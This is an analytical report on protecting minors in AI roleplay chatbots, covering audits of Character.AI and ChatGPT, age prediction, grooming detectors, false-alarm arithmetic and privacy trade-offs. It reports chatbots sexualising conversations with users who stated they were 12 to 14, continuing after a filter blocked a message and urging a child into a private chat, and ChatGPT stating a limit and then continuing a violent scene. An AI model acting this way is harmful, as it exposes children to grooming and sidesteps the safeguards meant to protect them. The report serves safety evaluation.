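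For each child, the researchers chose ten chatbots that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each one for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then continued with the 26 chatbots that offered their own ideas and asked questions, in conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. The conversations lasted about 50 hours in total.

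The researchers counted each reply that contained harmful content as one harmful interaction, regardless of its length. They logged 669 harmful interactions, including 296 in the category of grooming and sexual exploitation. That category ranged from flirting and excessive praise to simulated sexual acts, and included instructions to hide the relationship from parents. All the characters in these conversations were adults.

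These counts average about six grooming or sexual replies an hour, but they don't show what share of replies were harmful. If the chatbots replied once a minute, 50 hours would produce 3,000 replies, and about one in ten would be in this category. At three replies a minute, the share would be about one in thirty. Harmful replies also cluster, since one long scene can contain dozens. The groups published the full transcripts, so anyone could calculate the share by counting the replies.

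The choice of chatbots probably raised the count. The first round took 12.5 hours, so about three quarters of the time went to the 26 chatbots that took the initiative. These may also be the most likely to introduce a romance. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and the invented children often went along with an advance. Real teenagers may do the same, but it is not known how many would.

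Some failures came within minutes, while others developed as the conversation drifted. One story with a 14-year-old began as a time-travel adventure. The chatbot then introduced romance by having its character announce that the two had once been a couple, and the story later turned sexual.

In three of the published examples, Character.AI's filter blocked a message in which the character tried to begin a sexual scene, but the story continued each time. One character discussed how he and the 12-year-old could still be together, and another later returned to sexual content with a 14-year-old. The third pressed the child to continue in a more private chat. The paediatrician advising the researchers compared this to an offender moving a child off a monitored platform.

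The filter caught the worst message in all three cases, but the block apparently had no effect on later turns. The problem was less in classifying messages than in retaining the result. A blocked sexual message on a 12- or 14-year-old's account is reason enough to end the romance, and the operator already had records of both the block and the user's age. Carrying that information through the conversation would have served as a crude conversation-level classifier, without training a new model.

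The chatbots were told the user's age at the start, so better inference from age cues would not have helped. Some still got the age wrong later. One character, who had said he was 18, treated a 14-year-old as a year younger than himself, and another assumed that a 13-year-old was 17. In one conversation, a chatbot asked the user's age and the service blocked the answer, "13". The block removed an age cue that the model and any later detector could have used.

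The audit covered only user age. The researchers noticed chatbots that played young children, which would raise the question of character age, but did not test them.

Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024, including limits on what they could write and what chatbots could reply, so these failures occurred with those protections in place. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats later in 2025, which means the counts come from a service that teenagers can no longer officially use.

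### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for ChatGPT accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the weeks before the August 2026 launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports results for more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period.

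The institute looks for five severe harms, including sexual exploitation and grooming, and expects a product to handle at least 95% of the relevant prompts properly. For mental health, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT supplied one for 77% of those prompts before the launch and 74% after. ChatGPT fell below the 95% threshold on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania, but not on sexual exploitation.

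ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay both before and after the new teen settings launched, so the refusals can't be credited to those settings. They also don't prove that the product never fails. If the test had included 50 such requests, for example, a product that failed 6% of the time would still have refused all of them about one time in twenty. Direct requests are also relatively easy to detect, because a single message is enough to reveal the problem.

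Messages that assumed an existing romance drew ChatGPT into a romantic role more successfully than declarations of love did. When a tester asked whether it had been unfaithful, ChatGPT answered as a partner would. Such a question isn't explicit, and it resembles the middle of a story drifting toward sexual content more closely than a request for sexual roleplay does. ChatGPT also sometimes stated a limit on violent roleplay and then continued the scene, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent roleplay even when it is not graphic.

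The longest conversations concerned self-harm and eating disorders, so the assessment provides little evidence on whether the refusals would continue over a hundred turns of roleplay that gradually becomes more intimate. The institute also did not measure how well its reviewers agreed, and it acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two periods.

Results for ChatGPT do not carry over to other chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok, which offers companion characters, unsafe for teenagers because it identifies under-18s poorly and frequently produces sexual material.

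### Adult accounts that sounded like a child's

In the most relevant test for age cues, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they wrote about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and outside school hours. They mentioned homework, summer camps, school lockers and needing a parent's permission.

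None of the accounts switched to the teen settings, even after testers said they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age in its replies, so the cue had reached the model that writes them, but it had no visible effect on the system that sets an account's protections. The institute warns that a parent who reads such a reply may assume the protections are on.

This failure is harder to excuse because the testers were speaking as themselves. In roleplay, a stated age might belong to a character, which would be some reason to ignore it. OpenAI also says it uses the under-18 settings when it is unsure of a user's age. A user's statement that she is 13 should create that uncertainty, whatever age the account gives.

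However, the test used few accounts. If there were five, a system that switched 45% of such accounts within a week would switch none of them about one time in twenty. The system may also need longer than a week, and a model that considers usage patterns may not classify testers as teenagers when they send 140 prompts a day from accounts with little history. The result rules out a system that responds promptly and reliably to a stated age, but it doesn't rule out one that eventually identifies many real teenagers.

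Other features in the assessment also appeared to reset with each new chat. Testers saw two of the break reminders that ChatGPT is supposed to give teenagers, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. In another test, a user described alarming symptoms and then took the description back, and ChatGPT replied that it had removed the symptoms from its memory. A detector that relied on the same memory for age cues could lose them at the user's request.

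### Parent alerts and persistent questions

A third audit tested ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent's account. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, ran it from 13 to 16 October 2026, according to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026). The group set up one pair of parent and child accounts each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and gave each child's age as 13. Researchers asked ChatGPT 30 questions from each child's account, starting a new conversation for each question. The questions covered eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, but not sex or romance.

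The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then pressed ChatGPT on the other 71 questions for up to 20 minutes each and got harmful answers to another 49, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the group counted the unfinished attempts on that account as safe, so the final figure may be slightly low. OpenAI objected that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

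Persistence doubled the failures, but more chances to fail could explain the whole rise, as in CompanionEval, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. If every attempt had the same 41% chance of a harmful answer, two more attempts would produce one for 65% of the questions that hadn't received one on the first attempt, and three would do so for 79%. The observed share was 69%, and 20 minutes is enough time for many attempts.

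PBS reported that in a larger 2025 test, the same group, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, rated more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous.

The two ChatGPT audits also contain evidence of how OpenAI decides when to alert a parent. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, so a romance between a child and a character would not trigger one. But they are among the few live product features that seem to combine evidence over time.

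The Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and explicitly discussed a crisis on each for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only on accounts that testers had used for weeks, with two in 990 prompts before the launch and two in 450 after it. The two pre-launch alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how severe a message is.

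The October test makes that explanation less likely. Its accounts had been linked for at least a day and had no long history, yet the British and Irish parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide. The American and Canadian parents received none in at least five days. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the institute's accounts had not been linked that long. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

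A linking delay cannot explain everything either, since two of the four parents in October received no alert. According to Brinsa, trained staff review possible alerts before OpenAI contacts a parent, so an alert could be missing because of the classifier, the linking or the reviewers. Outside auditors can measure how long a warning takes, but they can rarely tell which part of the system caused the delay.

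| | Character.AI, 2025 | ChatGPT for Teens, July–September 2026 | Parent-linked ChatGPT, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5, for children of 12 to 15 | Many registered at 13 to 17, several at 19 | 4 registered at 13 |
| Amount of testing | About 50 hours with 50 chatbots | More than 4,000 prompts | 120 questions, 71 of them with follow-up |
| What counted as a failure | A reply with harmful content | Falling short of expert standards on five severe harms and wider principles | An answer that researchers judged harmful |
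| Sexual content | 296 grooming or sexual replies | All requests for romantic or sexual roleplay refused | Not tested |
| Timing | Some within minutes, some after a gradual build-up | Failures in single replies and in long crisis chats | 49 at once, 49 more within 20 minutes |

One clear failure in an audit is enough to show that a product can fail, and the Character.AI transcripts contain many. To estimate how often teenagers encounter such failures, researchers would need a sample of what teenagers actually write, which only the operators have.

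Neither audit tested whether a story on an adult account turns sexual after the user mentions something that suggests they are a minor, such as a school timetable. On Character.AI, the researchers stated the child's age outright, and the stories then became sexual. On ChatGPT accounts registered to adults, testers supplied age cues but did not report whether sexual roleplay remained available afterwards.

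### What the operators say they run

OpenAI has used age prediction since January 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, a machine-learning model bases its prediction on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about, and the age they state. Adults it wrongly places in the teen settings can leave them by proving their age through an outside identity-verification company. ChatGPT did not ask for such proof on any of the institute's test accounts.

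These signals describe an account over days or weeks, which suits an age estimate meant to last beyond one conversation. Timing and usage patterns also don't depend on whether the user is speaking in character. But they take time to emerge, so a 15-year-old with a new account could start a romantic roleplay on the first evening, before the system has any pattern to examine.

The institute complains that OpenAI has not released the safety data on individual features that outsiders would need to check its claims. For age prediction, the missing figures are how many minors the system finds and how many adults it misclassifies. Many teenagers register with their true age, so OpenAI could estimate the first figure by hiding those ages from the model and counting how many of these teenagers it still identifies. The estimate would probably be too high, because teenagers who register as adults may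 take more care to sound like adults.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that begin with a warning to people who seek child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

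This response goes further than the Character.AI filter did in 2025 because it stops the whole conversation, not just one message. It also keeps a record, since a second violation counts for more than a first. The announcement gave no error rates for the warnings, so it isn't known how often they interrupt someone writing about abuse for a legitimate reason or miss a story that develops slowly.

OpenAI did give figures for an image classifier that it released at the same time. It estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. It also estimated that flagged images would be about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find the 200, so the share of flagged images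 that are abusive would rise from 20% to 38%. A rise from 2% to 4% would fit the estimates equally well, so they don't show the actual share for either classifier.

Companies that tried the classifier early gave more direct figures. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualized children. These figures, a precision and a recall respectively, don't apply to conversations, and they don't describe a single operating point because they come from different companies and different images.

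The error rates probably concern images because images are easier to judge. A reviewer can assess most images by looking at them, but assessing a conversation may mean reading hundreds of turns, and the user's true age may still be unknown afterward. Error rates for chat therefore take more work to produce, though it is not impossible. Roblox, whose analysts already read flagged conversations, has not published the precision of its chat detector either.

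Anthropic takes a stricter approach than OpenAI. Koh reports that Anthropic requires every user to have an account, routinely analyses activity for signs that a user is under 18, and disables the accounts of those it identifies. Google limits the roles its Gemini chatbot can play for registered users under 18, but people can start a conversation without an account, so age limits tied to accounts can't protect those users.

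A false alarm does more harm when a company disables the account than when it switches the account to safer settings, so a company that disables accounts might reasonably wait for stronger evidence. It would then miss more minors. Koh gives no error rates that would show how Anthropic balances these two kinds of error.

Character.AI has the simplest rule, a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, but the ban works only for users the company recognises as minors. According to ParentsTogether Action, the service had no age verification as of August 2025. Several US states have since told a bankruptcy court that minors used the service without adequate checks from 2022 to 2025, and Brinsa infers that its archive probably contains many children's chats labelled as adults'. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat some children's writing as adults' because the children had entered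 false dates of birth.

| Operator and measure | Error rates given with the claim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: age prediction and automatic teen settings | None |
| OpenAI: warnings, removed conversations and 24-hour pauses | None |
| OpenAI: image classifier | Partial, and for images only |
| Anthropic: detecting and disabling under-age accounts | None |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chats for under-18s | None |

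Operators see real traffic, including conversations that no auditor would think to simulate, but they choose which figures to release. A company whose detector performs badly has little reason to publish the detector's recall, though not publishing it is weak evidence of poor performance when hardly any company does.

### What roleplay users report

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts by people who roleplay for their own enjoyment. Some users complained of too much sexual content, and many complained of too little.

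User posts suggest that the service's filter both blocked harmless scenes and missed explicit ones. One user complained that it had begun to block scenes as mild as cuddling or kissing, while others described or posted screenshots of explicit scenes that had got through. The posts can't show how often either happened, and the most recent are from about the end of 2024, before the ban on under-18s.

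Users disagreed about whether to blame unwanted content on the company, the person who created the character, or the user whose messages led up to it.

Some grooming signals are poor evidence in roleplay because they are common in character profiles. Kieserman's team found a power imbalance, such as a boss or celebrity character placed above the user, in 26% of the most popular profiles and 16% of randomly chosen ones. Unhealthy attachment, including jealousy and possessiveness, appeared in 18% and 9% respectively. A controlling or possessive manner would be a warning sign in a chat between an unknown adult and a child, but in roleplay it is a convention of romantic fiction, so a detector trained on grooming chats could flag a large share of ordinary stories.

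A few profiles were plainly unacceptable even without context. Some described intimate relationships between adults and minors, such as a teacher and an under-age pupil. Character.AI screened profiles with a basic keyword filter, but the researchers found a character described as a paedophile, which was still available several months after they reported it.

Profiles show only what creators intended. Deng and colleagues recorded actual chats on a roleplay service they built, with characters modelled on 500 popular ones from Character.AI and replies from GPT-4.1. They asked 102 adults who already used such services to chat on it for a week. Participants exchanged an average of about 170 pairs of messages each, enough for a story to drift.

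Deng's team grouped participants by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. When the moderation classifier began to flag content, and how long the flagged content continued, varied more in the three more vulnerable groups than in the healthy group. A fixed checkpoint, such as one at turn 50, would therefore work least well for vulnerable users. The team recommends safeguards that adapt to the course of a conversation.

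These chats are more natural than an auditor's, but the study differs from ordinary use. Participants knew that the researchers were storing their messages, and a mood survey interrupted them three times a day. The team excluded people with serious mental-health conditions. The same characters might behave differently on Character.AI because GPT-4.1 has its own pattern of refusals. Of the 102 participants, 93 said the service performed at least as well as they had expected, which is some evidence that it felt realistic.

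Because the study uses a moderation classifier to detect sexualized drift, it can miss scenes that became sexual in steps too small to trigger a flag. Checking the flagged pairs by hand can remove false alarms but can't recover these scenes. Estimating how many there were would require reading a random sample of whole conversations, including those with no flags.

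## What false alarms cost, and whom they hit

Operators publish almost no error rates, but researchers' figures are enough to estimate what would happen if an operator switched on a detector for minors or harmful conversations. The estimate depends heavily on how rare such users or conversations are. Whether the errors are tolerable depends on what the operator does to the people it flags.

### When one user in twenty is a minor

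Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 90.4% of the minors and wrongly flagged 6.25% of the adults in a test set split evenly between the two groups. Adults probably far outnumber minors on most roleplay services, so this table applies the same error rates to 10,000 users, 5% of them minors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 minors | 452 | 48 |
| 9,500 adults | 594 | 8,906 |

Only 452 of the 1,046 alarms (43%) are correct. An alarm is still good evidence that someone is a minor, because it is about 14.5 times as likely for a minor as for an adult. But there are 19 adults for every minor, so adults set off more than half of the alarms.

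| Share of users who are minors | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 94% |

An operator that already removes users who admit to being under 18 has fewer minors left to find, so its detector's precision will be lower than it would be on a service that removes nobody.

The 6% false-positive rate may be too high for ordinary adults, because Zhang's team chose adult dialogues that resemble a teenager's. Suppose only a fifth of a service's adults sound like teenagers, and the detector flags 1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then about 2%, and 70% of alarms are correct. But roleplay could push the rate up, since adults who play school pupils would supply age cues that Zhang's adults did not.

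Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged users would raise precision from 43% to 92% if the two detectors made independent mistakes. They probably wouldn't, because an adult whose talk of exams misleads one text classifier is likely to mislead another. A document check is prone to different mistakes, so it would add more information than a second text classifier.

### When one chat in ten thousand is harmful

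Grooming is much rarer than under-age use. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful chat but flags 2% of the harmless ones. That rate is realistic, since the older detector that An and colleagues retested had about the same one. In a million chats, the detector would flag all 100 harmful ones and 19,998 harmless ones. That is about 200 false alarms for each true one, a precision of 0.5%.

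For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The lowest rate among An's models was 0.34%, which would still give 34 false alarms for each correct one. The models' rates come from chats averaging 36 turns, and repeated checks over a long roleplay would produce more false alarms.

As An's retest of Vogt's detector also showed, a published precision means little unless the test had a realistic base rate.

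### Error figures from European messaging services

The European Union temporarily allows messaging companies to scan for child sexual abuse, and the companies have to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects their error rates, meaning the share of flagged or removed items that turned out to be mistakes.

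| Company | What it looked for | 2023 | 2024 | What counted as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Copies of known abuse images and videos | 1.14% | 0.54% | A human reviewer did not confirm the flag |
| Meta | Abuse material | 0.32% | 0.12% | The company reversed its action after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | New abuse material and grooming | 20% | 13% | Moderators took no action |

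Yubo's figures, the most relevant to chat, imply a precision of 80% and then 87%, far above the 0.5% in the grooming example. If one Yubo chat in 10,000 were harmful and the detector caught them all, a precision of 87% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0015%, more than a thousand times lower than 2%. It seems more likely that the detector flags only fairly obvious cases, that grooming is more common on Yubo, or both. The Commission's figures do not include recall, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

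Error rates also depend heavily on how errors are counted. Yubo suspended 7,720 European accounts in 2023 and restored about 50 after appeals. Counting only those reversals, as Meta does, would give Yubo an error rate of 0.6% instead of 20%. Part of that difference is a benefit of human review, because moderators dismissed many false alarms before anyone lost an account. But counting only reversals treats everyone who did not appeal as correctly flagged.

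Users appealed about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million actions in 2023, and 4.6% of those appeals succeeded. If the actions nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Meta's error rate would be 4.6%, about 14 times the rate it reported. The true rate probably lies between the two, since people have more reason to appeal when Meta is wrong.

Matching known images can work even when abuse material is too rare for a text classifier to be useful. Microsoft identified about one item in every 370,000 it scanned as abuse material. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless items would raise about 7,400 false alarms for each true one.

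Supporters and critics of scanning draw on different parts of this evidence. Agence Europe's *In derogation of 'e-Privacy' directive, a European Commission report demonstrates effectiveness* describes a December 2023 Commission report that credited voluntary detection with helping to identify thousands of children. Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against mass scanning, emphasises the Commission's 2025 admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he also objects to the error rates and the lack of a link between scanning and convictions. Both positions can be right, because scanning can help children even if nobody knows how many innocent people it affects.

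*EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026) reports that EU law will allow voluntary scanning until 2028, with end-to-end encrypted apps exempt. Negotiators failed to agree on a permanent law in late September, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). These rules cover messages between people, so the error rates are only a rough guide to how a filter on AI roleplay would perform.

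### What a wrong alarm costs

An operator can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed cases. Chehbouni's stricter threshold, for example, flagged 1% of harmless segments instead of 7%, but recall fell from 95% to 83%. If one chat in 10,000 is harmful, the stricter threshold would miss 12 more harmful chats per million but avoid about 60,000 false alarms, or about 5,000 for each additional miss.

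Whether this is a good exchange depends on what happens to those 5,000 people. Let H be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is right, C the harm it causes when the alarm is wrong, and p the probability that the alarm is right. The response does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

The weights in this table are invented, but they show how much the required certainty changes with the response.

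| Response | Harm prevented if right, compared with harm caused if wrong | Minimum probability that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the story from turning romantic | 20 times as large | 5% |
| Ask the user to confirm their age | 5 times as large | 17% |
| Close the account | One tenth as large | 91% |
| Report the user to the police | One hundredth as large | 99% |

Under these weights, the age alarm that is right 43% of the time justifies a softer story and an age check, but not closing the account. The grooming alarm that is right 0.5% of the time justifies none of the four responses. Someone who values a correct police report more highly would report at a lower probability, but would also have to accept more investigations of innocent people.

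Even the mildest response has a downside. Romantic roleplay is popular with adults, so many wrongly flagged users would notice the change, but the operator can reverse it within minutes.

Human review can make a weak alarm more reliable, but it takes time. Reading the roughly 20,000 flagged chats in the grooming example at ten minutes each would take about 3,350 hours, or 33 hours for each harmful chat found. A child-protection team might consider that well worth the time. But if reviewers wrongly upheld the alarm on just 1% of the harmless chats, they would uphold 200 false cases and at most 100 true ones. At least two thirds of the upheld cases would be wrong, which is too many to justify a police report under the weights above. A report would first need a second reviewer or evidence from outside the chat.

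A false report is hard to undo because it passes through several organisations. EDRi (2023), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that under the law then proposed, a new EU Centre would receive flagged messages and information about the user's profile, then forward all but the manifestly unfounded reports to the police. False reports also take investigators' time away from real ones. NCMEC, the US clearing house, counted 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024, according to the European Commission. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from more abuse, more detection or more mistakes.

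### A tiered scheme

An operator can match the response to the strength of the evidence. The following scheme is one way to do it for AI roleplay.

| Evidence | Response | Remedy if the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A few age cues for the user, and a story turning romantic | Continue the story without romance | Lift the limit when evidence of adulthood accumulates |
| Several independent cues, or a user who states an age under 18 | Apply teen settings to the account | Let the user confirm their age |
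| A character who is probably a minor in a scene turning sexual | Replace the reply, whatever the user's age | Restore the scene if a review establishes the character's age |
| Repeated violations, or signs that a real child may be in danger | Send the relevant passages to a trained reviewer | Clear the flag and delete the reviewer's copy |
| A serious violation that a reviewer confirms | Suspend or close the account | Offer an appeal to a different reviewer |
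| A reviewer's finding that a real child may be in danger | Report to the authorities | Send a correction to everyone who received the report |

An urgent danger to a real child would justify going straight to human review. In most other cases, the operator can start with the mildest response that prevents the harm.

OpenAI's treatment of suspected minors resembles the second row. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user keeps the account but gets the teen protections, an email, and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can then submit a live selfie or a government document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promised adults wrongly placed under these protections a fast and simple way to verify their age. This would be harder for someone who has neither a suitable document nor a face that the software judges to be adult.

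*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models choose between graded responses to possible online scams. Each model saw 300 scripted conversations about renting a home, 60 of them legitimate. At up to five points in each conversation, the model had to continue, ask for verification, warn the user or stop. The share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Some models intervened but misidentified what was wrong, while others identified the problem and did nothing.

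In roleplay, misidentifying the problem leads to the wrong remedy. For example, checking a user's identity document can't establish a character's age. An alarm therefore needs to record which rule it concerns and which cues triggered it, so that the operator can choose the right response and the user can dispute the alarm.

This is one reason not to act on a single score. A combined risk score could be high because the user is probably a minor, because a character is, or because two adults are writing something very explicit. The same score also means different things on different services, as the range from 13% to 94% in the age example shows.

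Waiting for a second signal can also do harm, because the sexual reply may reach a child in the meantime. A single strong score is a reasonable basis for replacing one reply, which the operator can undo, but a poor one for closing an account or making a police report.

### Adults who resemble the people a detector looks for

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 15% of adults study, teach or have another reason to talk about school. If a detector flags 30% of them and 2% of other adults, its overall false-positive rate is about 6%. It may also flag adults who write informally at a higher rate, even though writing style is weak evidence of age.

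OpenAI's age prediction has drawn complaints of this kind. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen settings and resented having to give more personal information to get out. The complaints show that the mistake happens, but the article gives no error rate. OpenAI uses the teen settings when it is unsure of a user's age, which would tend to put more adults in them.

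Briefly's *Details emerge about OpenAI's adult mode* reports that the system was making the opposite error, classifying minors as adults, 12% of the time in early 2026. That is a recall of 88% for minors, but a system that labelled a random 88% of users as minors would have the same recall. To judge the detector, outsiders would also need to know the share of adults it misclassifies.

Survivors of abuse may be flagged because their accounts contain the cues a grooming detector looks for. An adult who describes being abused at 12 may mention a child's age, sexual acts and an offender's demand for secrecy. Correct speaker binding would assign the age to the user's past self, but the detector must also recognise that the user is recounting the abuse rather than inventing or inviting it. Blocking the message could stop someone from disclosing abuse for the first time, and closing the account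 or reporting the user to the police could do much more damage.

Questions about sexual health can also combine age cues with sexual vocabulary. A user who asks about contraception and mentions living with parents could be an adult or a teenager. If the user is a teenager, the rule against sexual roleplay still applies, but it is no reason to refuse factual advice. A detector that treats all sexual vocabulary alike would block the advice along with the roleplay.

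Adults in lawful roleplay are probably the largest group at risk of being wrongly flagged, because sexual content and possessive characters are common in it. An's team describes sexual conversations between consenting adults that its model correctly did not flag. Neither An's nor Zhang's study gives a separate false-positive rate for survivors, people asking about sexual health or adults in sexual roleplay.

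Tests on hate speech provide a rough comparison. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 64% to 66% of harmless counter-speech, in which people quote or refer to hateful statements to oppose them. A survivor who repeats an abuser's words is in a similar position, because their purpose is the opposite of the abuser's. Sabadin's team also reviews earlier research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Another study found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

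### Uneven errors across languages

Sabadin's team also tested whether moderation systems work equally well across eleven languages. They compared a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, another guard model. The systems had to distinguish implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swearing, from harmless statements that resemble it. The team compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of native speakers (the average of their accuracy on hateful statements and their accuracy on harmless ones).

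Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard: harmless cases flagged | Larger Qwen3Guard: hateful cases missed | PolyGuard: harmless cases flagged | PolyGuard: hateful cases missed |
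|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Italian | 26% | 11% | 59% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The Hindi results show why a false-positive rate alone can mislead about how well guards treat a language's speakers. Both guards flagged few Hindi cases of any kind, so they flagged the fewest harmless cases in that language but also missed the most hate. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases than in any other language and missed more hateful ones than in any language except Hindi. Changing its threshold would reduce one of those errors only by increasing the other.

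A larger model did not close the gap for Arabic and Hindi. The average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to guessing.

The test covers hate speech, not grooming or age cues, and it uses guards that were built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. Its harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the guards would flag far fewer everyday messages. All three researchers are connected with Tuteliq, which sells behaviour-based detection, the approach they favour in the paper. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a detector tested in one language will work in another. Zhang's system has been tested only in Chinese, and many of its cues come from school life and examinations.

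Operators who compare error rates across languages also need enough test cases. Sabadin's team calculated that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and each had 100 test cases, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates. Detecting that one language has an error rate 10 points higher than the others takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The team recommends sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them.

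### The privacy cost of reading whole conversations

A conversation-level classifier has to keep earlier messages or a summary of them, whereas a per-message filter can discard each message after scoring it. The records that make the classifier accurate are unusually revealing. They list age cues, the person each cue describes, and every sexual scene with its participants. For an adult user, they amount to a file of sexual fantasies with notes on work, home and family. A data breach, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose that file.

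EDRi's objection that grooming detection may need parts of the message history is weaker for AI roleplay than for private messaging, because a roleplay service often stores the chat anyway to continue the story. But with monitoring, the operator also makes inferences about the user, and if it uses human review, strangers read the chat. Sabadin and colleagues support judging behaviour in context but acknowledge that doing so exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

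Inferring a user's age is intrusive even when the inference is right. An operator that inferred age only after a story turned romantic would still need access to earlier turns, but it would not have to profile users who only write adventure stories.

OpenAI lets eligible users avoid age prediction, which analyses their behaviour continuously, by verifying their age once through another company, Persona. Persona deletes the user's selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Someone who writes intimate fiction under a pseudonym may dislike both the continuous analysis and the disclosure to Persona.

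Deleting the records early would protect privacy, but the system could then no longer reassign a cue it had attributed to the wrong person. A reasonable compromise is to store short quotations instead of full transcripts, restrict who can see them, and delete them once the user has verified their age or the appeal period has ended. Records about characters would need a separate limit, since verifying the user's age does not establish a character's.

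### Weighing a missed child against false alarms

Child-safety groups generally consider failing to detect a child far worse than inconveniencing an adult. Fowler (2026) makes the Youth AI Safety Institute's case in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, arguing that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes failures such as the missing parental alerts in the institute's tests. On this view, many teenagers who are in no danger would lose access temporarily, while the harm to a child in crisis may be permanent.

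False alarms are easiest to justify when the response is mild. If sexual roleplay with a child is more than 5,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary interruption to an adult's story, then even the looser threshold in Chehbouni's test is worth using for interruptions. The same comparison would not justify 5,000 unnecessary police investigations.

Critics object to burdening everyone to protect a minority. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions and bans on chatbots for minors. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Ambrose argues that these measures inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead proposes targeted safeguards, parental controls and a "child flag" on devices. A parent would set the flag once,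 and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from that content.

Such a flag would rarely affect adults and would not require a chatbot company to collect more personal data. But it would not protect children whose parents never set it, and they may be the least supervised.

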